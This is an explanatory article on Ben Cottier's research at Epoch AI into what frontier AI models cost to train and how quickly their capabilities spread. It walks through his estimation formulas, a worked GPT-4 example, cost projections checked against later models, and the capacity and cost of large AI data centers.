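# Ben Cottier's research on the cost of training frontier AI models and the spread of their capabilities

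## Who Ben Cottier is and what his research measures

Ben Cottier studies what it costs to train the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and how quickly other developers and users obtain the same capabilities. He is a senior researcher at Epoch AI, where he leads the AI data centers project. Epoch AI is a research nonprofit that collects data on the inputs, progress and effects of AI and publishes most of it openly. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, a group of volunteers began the work in 2021 and founded the organisation after the success of their 2022 paper on trends in computing power.

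Before joining Epoch AI, Ben Cottier was a research fellow on the AI Governance & Strategy team at Rethink Priorities, a nonprofit research organisation. His Epoch AI staff page also lists earlier work as a software engineer and a master's degree in AI from the University of Edinburgh.

### Main studies

During that fellowship Cottier did most of the work for a series of posts, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, and dated its summary 21 December 2022. The series contains case studies of nine language models, including GPT-3, which OpenAI had described in May 2020, and similar models. Cottier uses "diffusion" to mean the spread of trained models, code, datasets and methods from one actor to others. The summary that Rethink Priorities published also contains policy proposals, such as that AI developers should avoid releasing large new datasets to everyone. His later work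 differs in this respect because Epoch AI, as it explains in *Funders*, makes no policy recommendations.

His first report on training costs, Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, followed six weeks later, on 31 January 2023. In it, Cottier estimated the cost of the computation used to train 124 systems that appeared between 2009 and 2022.

In November of that year, Cottier, Tamay Besiroglu and David Owen published *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), a comparison of companies. They found that Google, OpenAI and Meta led in citation impact, the size of their training runs and the methods that underlie large language models. Chinese companies such as Tencent and Baidu trailed on many of these measures, although much Chinese research appears outside the academic venues that the data cover. Newcomers had caught up fast. OpenAI held the record for training computation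 with GPT-4, and Anthropic, founded only in 2021, was close behind Google.

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest of the cost studies. Published in May 2024 and revised in February 2025, it estimates the cost of the hardware and electricity used to develop frontier models and, for four of them, the cost of research staff as well. The AI Index, an annual survey of the field based at Stanford University, supported the work with a grant, and three of the six authors had Stanford affiliations. The paper defines a frontier model as one of the ten models with the most training compute at the time of its release. Forty-one models released from October 2015 to the end of 2023 qualified. Because the definition considers only compute, it would exclude a very capable model trained with little of it.

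In November 2024 Cottier returned to studying diffusion as lead researcher on a report about open models. He told TIME that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. Colleagues including Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards made the later estimates of this lag in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

Since November 2025, Cottier's publications have been about AI data centers. That month his employer, Epoch AI, launched a public database of the large ones. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes the database. Cottier, Yafah Edelman, Rohan Parekh and others at Epoch AI collected the data, using satellite images and permits to work out each site's computing capacity, power capacity and completion date. These sites cost far more than training a single model. In Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Cottier and Edelman estimate that construction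 and computing equipment for one OpenAI site, Stargate Abilene, cost $32 billion. They expected the site to have more than 250 times the computing power of the supercomputer that trained GPT-4.

By September 2026 the database covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity, at 86 sites. Amelia Michael and Cottier had by then calculated that a typical data center with one gigawatt of power costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Cottier's report of 6 November 2026 is about a Huawei data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI estimates that it has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

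### Training runs, FLOP and chip-hours

The models in these studies are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a great many adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers. To train a language model, a developer feeds it long stretches of text, compares its prediction of the next word fragment with the actual one, and shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. A training run is the whole process, in which computers repeat this step an enormous number of times. For a frontier model, a run uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. These chips are usually graphics processing units (GPUs) or, at Google, the company's own tensor processing units (TPUs).

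The final training run is the one that produces the released model. Developers run smaller experiments before it, and sometimes make failed attempts, then evaluate the model and adjust it further afterward. Most of Cottier's figures cover only the final run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computation in total as the final run alone.

The unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part. Training compute is the number of FLOP used to train the final version of a model. GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a 2 followed by 25 zeros. The largest training runs probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

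Developers seldom publish the figure itself. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives two ways round this. One can count the operations from the model's design and the amount of training data, since the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of adjustable values multiplied by the number of examples. Or one can start from the hardware and the training time:

training compute (FLOP) = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak speed (FLOP per second) × utilisation

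A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour, so 1,000 chips running for 100 hours use 100,000 chip-hours. The factor of 3,600 converts hours into seconds. Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for the most operations the chip can perform in a second. It depends on the number format, because chips generally process shorter, less precise numbers faster.

Utilisation is the fraction of that peak speed that the run achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips across the network, and Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs spread over many chips. Suppose a chip has a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second and runs at 40% utilisation. It performs 1.44 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations in one hour, so a run the size of GPT-4's would need about 14 million chip-hours, or 58 days on 10,000 chips. At 30% utilisation, the same run would take 77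 days on those chips.

Those extra 19 days cost money because a developer pays for the time it occupies a chip, however much of the chip's speed it uses. Most of Cottier's later cost estimates therefore use chip-hours. He lacked the data to do this in his 2023 report, so he worked from estimates of training compute and assumed 35% utilisation for every system.

### Weights, and open and closed models

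A training run produces the model's weights, the final set of adjusted numbers. The weights are ordinary data, so anyone who has a copy can duplicate it. With suitable hardware, they can also run the model or train it further for a new purpose. A model such as BLOOM, which has 176 billion weights, needs several GPUs at once.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights to itself. Users of OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude send requests to the company's computers, on terms that the company sets and can change. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, though the developer may still attach conditions. Meta's licence for its Llama models ruled out military use, but TIME pointed out that such terms are hard to enforce after the download and that nobody can recall a model once it is public.

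"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source", though people often use the two interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative, which has long set the standard for open source, also requires the developer to share the training data and code, which Meta did not do for Llama. Some cases fall in between, such as OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3, which researchers could download only with approval.

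### Why he counts dollars as well as FLOP

FLOP are the better unit for some purposes. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and comparing FLOP with test results shows how efficiently developers turn computation into performance. But FLOP are a misleading measure of economic effort, because computation gets cheaper every year. In his 2023 report, Cottier relied on an earlier finding that GPU performance per dollar doubles about every two and a half years. At that rate, a given amount of computation costs one sixteenth as much after a decade, so a developer could run ten times as many operations as a rival had run ten years before and still spend over a third less.

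Only the dollar figure shows how much money a developer gives up for a model, and so how much it is willing to risk on the result. Cottier wrote his report for Epoch AI intending such figures to help forecast the pace of AI progress, which depends on economic conditions as well as the difficulty of the research. He also wanted them to indicate who could afford to develop transformative AI, meaning future systems with an effect at least as large as the industrial revolution's.

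The dollar estimates are uncertain because each depends on other estimates, of training compute, hardware prices and how long a chip stays in use. Cottier warned in 2023 that the true costs might be several times higher or lower. The price of computation also varies between companies. One that designs its own chips pays less per hour of use than a customer who rents them, but it has already paid to develop them. Cottier therefore trusts the growth rate of costs more than the figure for any one model, since an error that changes all the estimates by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate.

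### How cost and diffusion fit together

Training cost limits who can build a frontier model first. Cottier and colleagues expect that, if the historical trend continues, only the best-funded organisations will be able to pay for one. Diffusion, the spread of a capability to others, determines how long the first developer is the only one with that capability. If a company then publishes the weights of an equally good model, others can use it without paying to train one.

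The GPT-3 case studies already addressed both cost and diffusion. Cottier concluded that access to computing power had been the main obstacle for developers who wanted a model like GPT-3, ahead of expertise. That obstacle shrank quickly. He estimated that Meta's final training run for OPT-175B, two years after GPT-3, cost about a seventh as much as GPT-3's, partly because newer chips were more efficient. According to Rethink Priorities, the effects of diffusion he considered most important included changes in which developer leads, by how much, and how many others remain serious contenders.

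A developer that is always a year behind never reaches the frontier, however cheaply it matches older models. This matters for competition between companies or countries, which depends on the distance to the leader. For misuse, the important date is when a dangerous capability becomes available to anyone who wants it, and a constant lag only postpones that date. "How Far Behind Are Open Models?" (2024) suggests that policymakers and AI companies can use the delay to examine what the newest closed models can do before open models can do the same.

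## How to estimate what a frontier model cost to train

Developers rarely publish what they spent on a model, so outsiders have to estimate it from the chips used and the time training took. Cottier and colleagues do this in three ways. The amortised cost is the value the hardware loses during the final training run, plus the cost of electricity. The cloud-price cost is what the same number of chip-hours would cost to rent. The development cost also includes experiments and research staff pay. Cottier made these estimates with Robi Rahman, Tamay Besiroglu and David Owen of Epoch AI and with Loredana Fattorini and Nestor Maslej of Stanford.

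The revised paper covers 41 models and gives 90% confidence intervals. The 2024 version by Cottier and colleagues covered 45 models and gave 95% intervals. Those older numbers still appear in Epoch AI's summary of the work, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). In both versions, the amortised cost grows by 2.4 times a year.

### What the hardware costs to buy

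The calculation starts with the price of one chip. Cottier and colleagues collected 52 purchase prices and 90 rental prices for 24 types of AI hardware between 2015 and 2023. For a GPU, they used the earliest purchase price they could find.

GPUs are installed in servers, which also contain ordinary processors, memory and connections between the GPUs. To find out how much the server adds to the price, the authors compared the price of an NVIDIA DGX server, which holds eight GPUs, with the price of eight separate GPUs. The server cost 1.54 times as much for the P100 chip, 1.69 times for the V100 and 1.66 times for the A100. For other chips they use an average of 1.64. The network connecting the servers makes up about 19% of the price of the whole cluster in an NVIDIA reference design, so the authors multiply by a further 1.23 (1 ÷ 0.81).

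acquisition cost per chip = GPU price × 1.64 × 1.23

hardware acquisition cost = acquisition cost per chip × number of chips

A cluster therefore costs about twice as much as the chips in it. The network's share depends on the cluster's size and layout, and another hardware expert gave a range of 10% to 20%.

Google's TPUs have no purchase price, because Google rents some of them out but has never sold any. The authors made a low and a high estimate, each by comparison with a GPU:

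TPU cost = GPU cost × (TPU speed ÷ GPU speed) × date adjustment

The date adjustment accounts for older hardware costing more for the same speed. For the low estimate, the GPU cost is the manufacturing cost of an NVIDIA H100 and its server, about $8,665. The TPU v4 of 2021 has 28% of the H100's speed and a date adjustment of 1.48, which gives about $3,570, or $2,200 for the chip without the server. This figure leaves out Google's design costs and the added expense of making chips in smaller numbers. The high estimate, about $12,100, is based on the sale price of the most similar GPU, which includes NVIDIA's profit. The final estimate is the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product), about $5,200. The final estimates for all four TPU versions are between $5,000 and $5,500.

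### How much of it to charge to one model

The hardware is still there when training ends, and the developer can use it for the next model. Cottier and colleagues therefore charge a training run only for the value that the hardware loses while the run lasts. They assume that a chip loses value because newer chips offer more computation per dollar, at a rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate it keeps 72% of its value after one year and 52% after two. Some of this loss happens before training begins:

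start value per chip = acquisition cost per chip ÷ 10<sup>0.14 × years from availability to start of training</sup>

For GPUs, "availability" means 90 days after the chip went on sale, which allows time for delivery. The second formula gives the loss during the run itself:

amortised hardware cost ≈ start value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

There are 8,760 hours in a year, so the bracket converts chip-hours to chip-years. The last two terms multiply to about 0.32, the fraction of its value that a chip would lose in a year if it kept losing value at its initial pace. The loss slows as the value falls, so over a full year the formula gives 32% where the exact figure is 28%. Most runs are much shorter, which makes the error small. The authors accept this error because they can often estimate chip-hours without knowing either the number of chips or the length of the run.

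The cost estimates leave out broken chips, which NVIDIA repairs or replaces under warranty. The cluster that trained BLOOM had 384 A100 chips, with one or two failures a week. Even if two failures a week had each destroyed a chip, the chips would have lasted 3.7 years on average.

Electricity is a separate item:

energy cost = price per kilowatt-hour × rated power per chip × average share of rated power × data center overhead × chip-hours

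The rated power, in kilowatts, includes the chip's share of its server. During training, GPU servers draw about 75% of their rated power and TPU servers about 43%. The overhead for cooling and power distribution adds 10% in the largest cloud companies' data centers and 25% elsewhere.

### A worked example: GPT-4

OpenAI has not disclosed what hardware it used to train GPT-4. The usual figures, about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, come from *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023), an article in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis based on many unnamed sources. Epoch AI uses these figures in its dataset of GPU clusters, where the same entry lists 30 April 2022 as the date the cluster began operating and August 2022 as the end of training.

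Over 95 days, this comes to 57 million chip-hours. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025), in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, took the same total from Epoch AI's data and estimated that the run used 32.8 gigawatt-hours of electricity. An A100 cost $15,000 in 2020. It went on sale that May, so by the rule in Cottier's paper it was available from mid-August, 1.72 years before training began. The electricity price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour is an assumption, but it hardly affects the total cost.

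| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition cost per chip | $15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23 | $30,600 |
| Acquisition cost of the cluster | $30,600 × 25,000 | about $770 million |
| Start value per chip | $30,600 ÷ 10<sup>0.14 × 1.72</sup> | $17,600 |
| Chip-years | 57,000,000 ÷ 8,760 | 6,507 |
| Amortised hardware cost | $17,600 × 6,507 × 0.322 | about $37 million |
| Energy cost | 32.8 million kWh × $0.08 | about $3 million |
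| Amortised cost with energy | $37 million + $3 million | about $40 million |

The paper's figures are $800 million to acquire the hardware and $40 million for the amortised cost, which is only 5% of the acquisition cost. By the paper's model, the chips had already lost 43% of their value when the training run began, and they lost about 8% of their remaining value during it.

That 43% looks high, because Cottier and colleagues list an A100 price of $12,500 for 2022, only 17% below the 2020 price. If the start value followed the 2022 price, the hardware cost of the run would be about $54 million. The depreciation rate reflects only hardware progress, while a chip's resale price also depends on demand.

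The choice of chip can make a large difference to training cost. Google's Gemini Ultra took more than twice as much training compute as GPT-4, according to Epoch AI, yet its amortised cost was only $30 million. Cottier and colleagues say the cost was low because Google avoids NVIDIA's markup by making its own TPUs, and because the TPU v4 had, by their formula, lost more than half its value between its announcement and the training of Gemini Ultra.

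Across all the frontier models, AI chips make up 44% of the amortised cost on average. The rest of the server accounts for 29%, the network between servers for 17% and energy for 9%.

### What renting would cost

The cloud-price method needs only one formula:

cloud-price cost = rental price per chip-hour × chip-hours

Choosing the cloud price takes most of the work. Cottier and colleagues picked the provider that each developer most likely used, such as Microsoft Azure for OpenAI, and the price closest to the date when the developer would have obtained the hardware. They used the rate for a three-year commitment, even when the developer probably committed for less time. When they asked cloud providers for quotes, they found that actual prices were negotiable and could be far below advertised prices.

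Estimates based on rental prices are about twice as high as the amortised costs on average. A rental price includes electricity, networking and the provider's profit. Most frontier developers own their chips or have private agreements with a cloud company, so they pay less than the public rate. The authors therefore recommend the amortised method for frontier models wherever the data allow it. An amortised cost can also be broken down into components, unlike a rental price.

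The two costs grow at nearly the same rate, 2.4 and 2.5 times a year, because overstating a cost by a constant factor does not affect its growth. This agreement is good evidence that the treatment of prices did not distort the trend. It is not evidence that the chip-hours are correct, since both methods use the same figures.

A company that rents its chips spends what it pays in rent. OpenAI owned little AI hardware in 2024, so Epoch AI used rental prices to estimate the cost of the final training run of GPT-4.5, which came out in early 2025. It estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values near the middle of those ranges (60,000 chips, 120 days and $2) give about $350 million, and the highest values give $1.2 billion.

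### Adding experiments and staff

Neither method covers the work that leads up to the final run. Cottier and colleagues estimated the full development cost of four models: GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

The authors first multiplied the compute of the final run by a factor to cover experiments and other work around it. The evidence for this factor is thin. OpenAI trained smaller versions of GPT-3 that took about 14% as much compute as the main one, which sets a minimum. In the BLOOM project, smaller models took about 63% of the compute. Meta's researchers put the total cost of OPT-175B at roughly twice that of its largest run, and an estimate for all of Meta's AI infrastructure put the ratio of experimentation to training at one to two. The authors used a range of 1.2 to 4 for the factor, with a median of 2.2.

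For OpenAI in 2024, the factor was probably higher. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of figures the company gave investors, that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training that year. On middling assumptions, the final run of GPT-4.5 would account for $350 million of this, and the other models OpenAI released around that time probably took far less. Some of the $5 billion must have gone to models released later or never, so the comparison does not give a multiplier for any single model, but it does suggest that a median of 2.2 is too low for a large developer today.

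Staff costs come from a chain of assumptions:

staff cost = number of contributors × share of working time × annual pay × years of development

The authors counted the contributors named in each model's technical report. For most models, they assumed that a contributor spent between 5% and 80% of full-time hours on the project, with a median of 20%. They took pay figures from two websites that collect salary data. To base salaries of $140,000 to $160,000, they added 25–40% for taxes and benefits and $35,000 to $490,000 a year for company shares. The median total was $330,000. At the median values, the 284 contributors to GPT-4 amount to about 57 full-time employees, who would cost $19 million a year.

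With equity included, research staff make up 29–49% of the development cost, hardware 47–64% and energy 2–6%. Without equity, the staff share falls to 19–33%. These proportions changed little between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although the number of contributors rose from 25 to 284 and the amortised hardware cost from $4 million to $90 million. The authors warn against extending this pattern to later models because it rests on so few cases.

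The 49% figure is for Gemini Ultra and is probably too high. Google's cheap TPUs reduce the hardware cost, which makes the staff share larger. Google also named 941 contributors, more than three times as many as OpenAI did for GPT-4. The authors tried to correct for this by using different working hours for each role. They assumed the 428 people listed simply as "Contributors" typically gave about 1% of their time, but think even this may be too much.

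### How far off the estimates can be

To measure the uncertainty, Cottier and colleagues gave every input a plausible range, drew values from those ranges at random many times and looked at how much the resulting cost varied. The 90% intervals, as multiples of the central estimate, are wide:

| Cost | Models trained on GPUs | Models trained on TPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition cost | 0.5 to 2 | 0.2 to 4 |
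| Amortised cost with energy | 0.3 to 4 | 0.2 to 5 |

An amortised cost estimate is accurate to within a factor of three or four for a model trained on GPUs and a factor of five for one trained on TPUs. GPT-4's estimated cost of $40 million could be as low as $12 million or as high as $160 million. Two of the largest sources of error are chip-hours, which are uncertain by a factor of three, and TPU prices, which are uncertain by a factor of four. Price estimates differ even within Epoch AI's own records, where the cluster dataset values the GPT-4 hardware at $560 million, 30% less than the paper does.

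Even the wide interval may be too narrow for GPT-4, because its hardware and training time are known only secondhand. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its model database, gives GPT-4 as the example of a "speculative" record, for which the true value may be 31 times higher or lower.

Changing the depreciation rate changes the estimated cost less than proportionally, because two effects partly cancel. A faster rate makes the chips worth less when training starts, but it also makes them lose a larger share of that value during the run. When Cottier and colleagues lowered the rate from 0.14 to 0.10, estimated costs fell by 15% on average. A rate of 0.18 raised them by 10%, and an extreme rate of 0.3 by 30%.

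The estimates could be compared with real spending for only two models, BLOOM and OPT-175B. BLOOM's developers had a grant of €3 million for the whole project, and the final training run used 37% of the project's energy. If it also used 37% of the money, it cost about $1.2 million. The amortised estimate is $0.8 million and the cloud-price estimate is $2 million, so the real cost seems to be between them. For OPT-175B, Meta's training log gives a cost of $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or $1.98 million. The cloud-price estimate of $1.5 million is 25% too low, and the amortised estimate of $700,000 is 65% too low.

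The amortised method gave a lower cost than the developers' figures both times. This may be partly because the developers' figures are closer to rental prices than to depreciation, in which case the two measure slightly different things. Both models also took far less compute than GPT-4, which used about 50 times as much as OPT-175B, so they only weakly test the estimates for the largest runs.

The estimates exclude spending on training data, data center buildings, maintenance, data center employees' wages, and interest on loans to buy hardware. All of these omissions make the estimates too low.

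### Which cost to use

Amortised cost is the right measure for judging whether a model pays for itself, because the developer will go on using the same chips for other models and for serving customers. Acquisition cost better measures the barrier to entering the field, because a company that wanted its own cluster like GPT-4's had to find about $800 million before training began, and it risked the chips losing value or standing idle. A newcomer can avoid this barrier by renting, if a cloud provider has enough spare chips, and the cloud price is then the right one for its budget.

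Development cost is the best guide to the cost of the whole effort. If the $90 million of hardware was 47–64% of GPT-4's total development cost, OpenAI spent roughly $140–190 million developing the model, about four times the figure for the final training run.

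## Projecting training costs and checking the projections

In January 2023 Cottier published two very different growth rates for training costs in a report for Epoch AI. Across all 124 systems in the report, the cost of the final training run had grown by 0.49 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, with a 90% interval of 0.37 to 0.56. One OOM is a factor of ten, so costs had multiplied by about 3.1 each year. For the 25 "large-scale" systems, which used unusually large amounts of compute for their time, costs had grown by only 0.2 OOM a year (0.1 to 0.4) since late 2015, or about 1.6 times.

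The choice between these rates makes a large difference over a decade. Cottier estimated when a single training run would cost more than $233 billion, about 1% of US GDP in 2021, a threshold he took from a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra. His simple extrapolation started from Minerva, a Google language model that cost $3.27 million to train, the most of any system in his data. If costs grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, they would pass $233 billion in 2032.

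His best guess was 2040, with a 90% interval of 2033 to 2062. He started from a cost of $380 million in 2025, which he had corrected for likely biases in his estimates, and assumed growth of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year because he expected spending growth to slow. He warned that these adjustments relied partly on intuition. He also pointed out that the cost of the largest systems could not keep growing so much more slowly than that of the rest, because the cost of the average system would soon overtake it.

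### Why the later growth rate was higher

Cottier and colleagues estimated in their 2024 paper that the cost of training frontier models grew by a factor of 2.4 a year (0.38 orders of magnitude), with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. At that rate, costs double every nine months. Excluding models trained on Google's TPUs, whose hardware costs are the least certain, raised the estimate to a factor of 3.0 a year (2.4 to 3.7) but left only 22 models.

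Much of the increase since the 2023 report probably comes from the choice of models. The report used systems far above the general trend in compute. When Cottier and his colleagues tried a similar rule on the data for the 2024 paper, it left out many early models and produced a flatter line than the other rules. Taking the ten largest models at each date keeps the cheap early ones, and the growth rate is similar with the top three, five or twenty.

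AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing programs that DeepMind described in October 2017, strongly affected the 2023 result. Epoch AI now estimates that they cost $500,000 and $600,000 to train, while GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, cost about $4,000. Such expensive models near the start of a small sample make the fitted trend flatter. The 2023 sample also ended in mid-2022, before GPT-4.

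The later paper also had better price data. In 2023 Cottier priced most systems from a single trend for all GPUs, whereas the 2024 paper uses prices for the chips developers actually used. This probably changed the size of the estimates more than their growth rate. Cottier had already tried actual chip prices in 2023, which roughly doubled the costs on average but left the growth rate for large systems at 0.2 OOM a year. Only six large systems were left in that test, so it is weak evidence.

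### How cost growth follows from compute growth

Costs rise more slowly than training compute because each dollar buys more computation every year:

cost growth = growth in training compute ÷ growth in computation per dollar

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Dividing the first rate by the second gives cost growth of about 3.4 times a year. Epoch AI's 90% interval for compute growth is 4 to 6 times a year, which would put cost growth between 2.7 and 4.0. The dashboard's own figure for cost growth is 3.5 times a year, well above the 2.4 in the 2024 paper, perhaps because the paper covers every kind of frontier model and starts in 2015.

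The division leaves out several things:

- **Timing.** Developers often train on chips they bought a year or two earlier, so better prices reach training runs late. The gains are also uneven. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.
- **Number formats.** Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* credits the move to less precise formats with an eightfold improvement over ten years. A price trend that keeps the format fixed, such as the 32-bit trend behind the 2024 paper's depreciation rate, misses this gain.
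- **Utilisation.** Lower utilisation raises the cost of the same training compute.
- **Other hardware and energy.** Servers, networks and electricity do not fall in price at the same rate as chips.

### The billion-dollar training run

The 2024 paper's best-known projection is that the most expensive publicly announced model will cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. Cottier and colleagues started with GPT-4's amortised cost of $40 million in March 2023 and multiplied it by 2.4 for each year after that. Over 3.8 years, this gives $40 million × 2.4<sup>3.8</sup>, or about $1.1 billion. The table shows how much the projection depends on the growth rate.

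| Growth per year | July 2025 | Start of 2027 | Passes $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 times (low end of interval) | $200 million | $560 million | November 2027 |
| 2.4 times (central estimate) | $310 million | $1.1 billion | November 2026 |
| 2.9 times (high end of interval) | $480 million | $2.3 billion | March 2026 |
| 3.0 times (without TPUs) | $520 million | $2.6 billion | February 2026 |

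The starting figure is also uncertain. The paper's error range for the cost of GPT-4 is $12 million to $160 million, which gives a central projection for 2027 of $330 million to $4.5 billion.

The best available check is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it cost $490 million to train, 1.6 times the central projection for that month. This implies that the record training cost grew about 2.9-fold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. Both models used NVIDIA chips, so it makes sense that this rate is close to the one calculated without models trained on TPUs.

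The Grok 4 figure is rough. Epoch AI estimated that training took 246 million hours on H100 chips, based on what it knew about Grok 3's training and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up. It calculated the cost once from rental prices of around $2 an hour and once from depreciation and electricity. Both methods gave $490 million, but they use the same estimate of chip-hours, which comes largely from vague public statements by xAI. A gap of 1.6 times is well within the error of such estimates, so the comparison supports the general size of the projection but cannot show that one growth rate in the table is better than another.

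Cottier's 2023 forecasts can also be compared with the cost of Grok 4. His adjusted guess of $380 million for 2025 was close, with a 90% interval of $55 million to $1.5 billion. The unadjusted trend for large systems predicted only $80 million by the beginning of 2030, but Grok 4 cost six times that in 2025.

As of early December 2026, Grok 4 is still the most expensive model to train in Epoch AI's published list, at about $500 million, and no estimate has passed $1 billion. The next highest is $50 million, for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year, but nothing in the list confirms this.

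A developer may still have spent $1 billion. Grok 4 is the only model on the list released after August 2024. Epoch AI includes a model in the underlying data only if the developer has announced it and there is enough information to estimate its compute. For many leading models there is very little. Epoch AI labels its compute estimate for GPT-4.5 "low-precision" and the one for GPT-4.1 "speculative", and neither model has a cost in the list. Because the list omits some models, its highest cost is a lower bound on the true maximum, provided that the Grok 4 estimate is not too high. If costs had grown by 2.4 times a year from Grok 4 onward, the record would have passed $1 billion in about May 2026.

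The real record may also have grown more slowly because the big companies put much of their compute into experiments to find better training methods, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that developers need to get the method right before committing to a long and costly run. Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model but was not much better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. The billion-dollar projection is therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

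### How much research a final run requires

If companies spend so much on experiments, the cost of a final training run is a poor guide to their total spending. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared the two for OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The Chinese companies had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the training compute of the models each company released, converted it into dollars at rental prices, and divided the result by a year's spending on research computing.

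| Company | Research computing in a year | Share spent on final runs | Total ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10 |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | 8 |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |

MiniMax's share is the least certain. About 40% of its training total comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost Denain and Wu could only narrow to between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. The table measures spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations, because chips tend to sit idle more during research than in a final run.

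All three ratios are above the range of 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues used to estimate a model's total development compute from its final run. But a year's research spending also covers work on other models. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on research computing in a year, with $100 million going to the final run of its one new model, $120 million to that model's experiments, and $780 million to everything else. The factor for the model is 2.2, the paper's median, but the year's spending is 10 times the cost of the final run.

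The new figures are therefore compatible with the multiplier, but they show how much spending it can leave out. Later models depend on that other $780 million, even if it isn't assigned to any single model. For a company that wants to remain at the frontier, the yearly total better measures what it has to pay.

### What it costs to build the capacity

In the 2024 paper, the up-front cost of buying the chips, servers and networks behind frontier models grew by a factor of 2.5 a year (2.1 to 3.0). Applied to the $800 million for GPT-4's cluster, that rate gives about $22 billion by November 2026.

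Cottier's work on data centers suggests that the largest sites now cost more than this. He and Amelia Michael estimate that a one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion up front, including the building and the power equipment as well as the computers. The calculation, which Epoch AI describes as a stylised model, assumes electricity from the grid, average US prices and servers with NVIDIA's GB200 chips. With the up-front cost spread over the life of the equipment, such a site costs about $8.5 billion a year. That rises to $13 billion if the computers last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. Epoch AI has a similar estimate for a real site, New Carlisle, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses. It puts the capital cost there at $35 billion for about 1.1 gigawatts.

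In a June 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, Cottier found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. He measured capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same total peak speed. The record rose from 80,000 in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026, but only ten sites or expansions set a record in that time. When Cottier varied the data at random to allow for errors, most of the growth rates fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year.

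By November 2026 the largest site was Colossus 2, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Cottier doesn't expect a much larger one until the second half of 2027, when he expects growth to return to the trend as Meta and others finish new sites. If chip performance per dollar keeps growing 1.49 times a year, capacity growth of 3.3 times a year means the cost of the largest site rises about 2.2 times a year. This is close to the paper's growth rate for training costs, which comes from separate data.

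### The one-gigawatt projection

Cottier and colleagues also projected the power that a training run would need. Power capacity had grown by a factor of 2.2 a year (1.9 to 2.6), and Gemini Ultra had the highest figure, about 35 megawatts in December 2023. If that growth continued, the largest run would need one gigawatt in 2028.

Data centers of that size already exist. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists New Carlisle at about 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment alone, and Colossus 2 at about 946. Adding cooling and power distribution, as the paper's figures do, would put both sites above one gigawatt. The paper's projection for November 2026 is about 350 megawatts. Epoch AI's power estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so error in them alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

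Companies divide sites between several tasks and customers, however, so a one-gigawatt site does not imply a one-gigawatt training run. Anthropic and the software company Cursor, for example, both use Colossus 2 alongside its owner. No public evidence shows that a single run has filled such a site. The capacity arrived more than a year before the projected date, which makes a run of this size by 2028 more likely, but the projection is still unresolved.

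### How long the growth can continue

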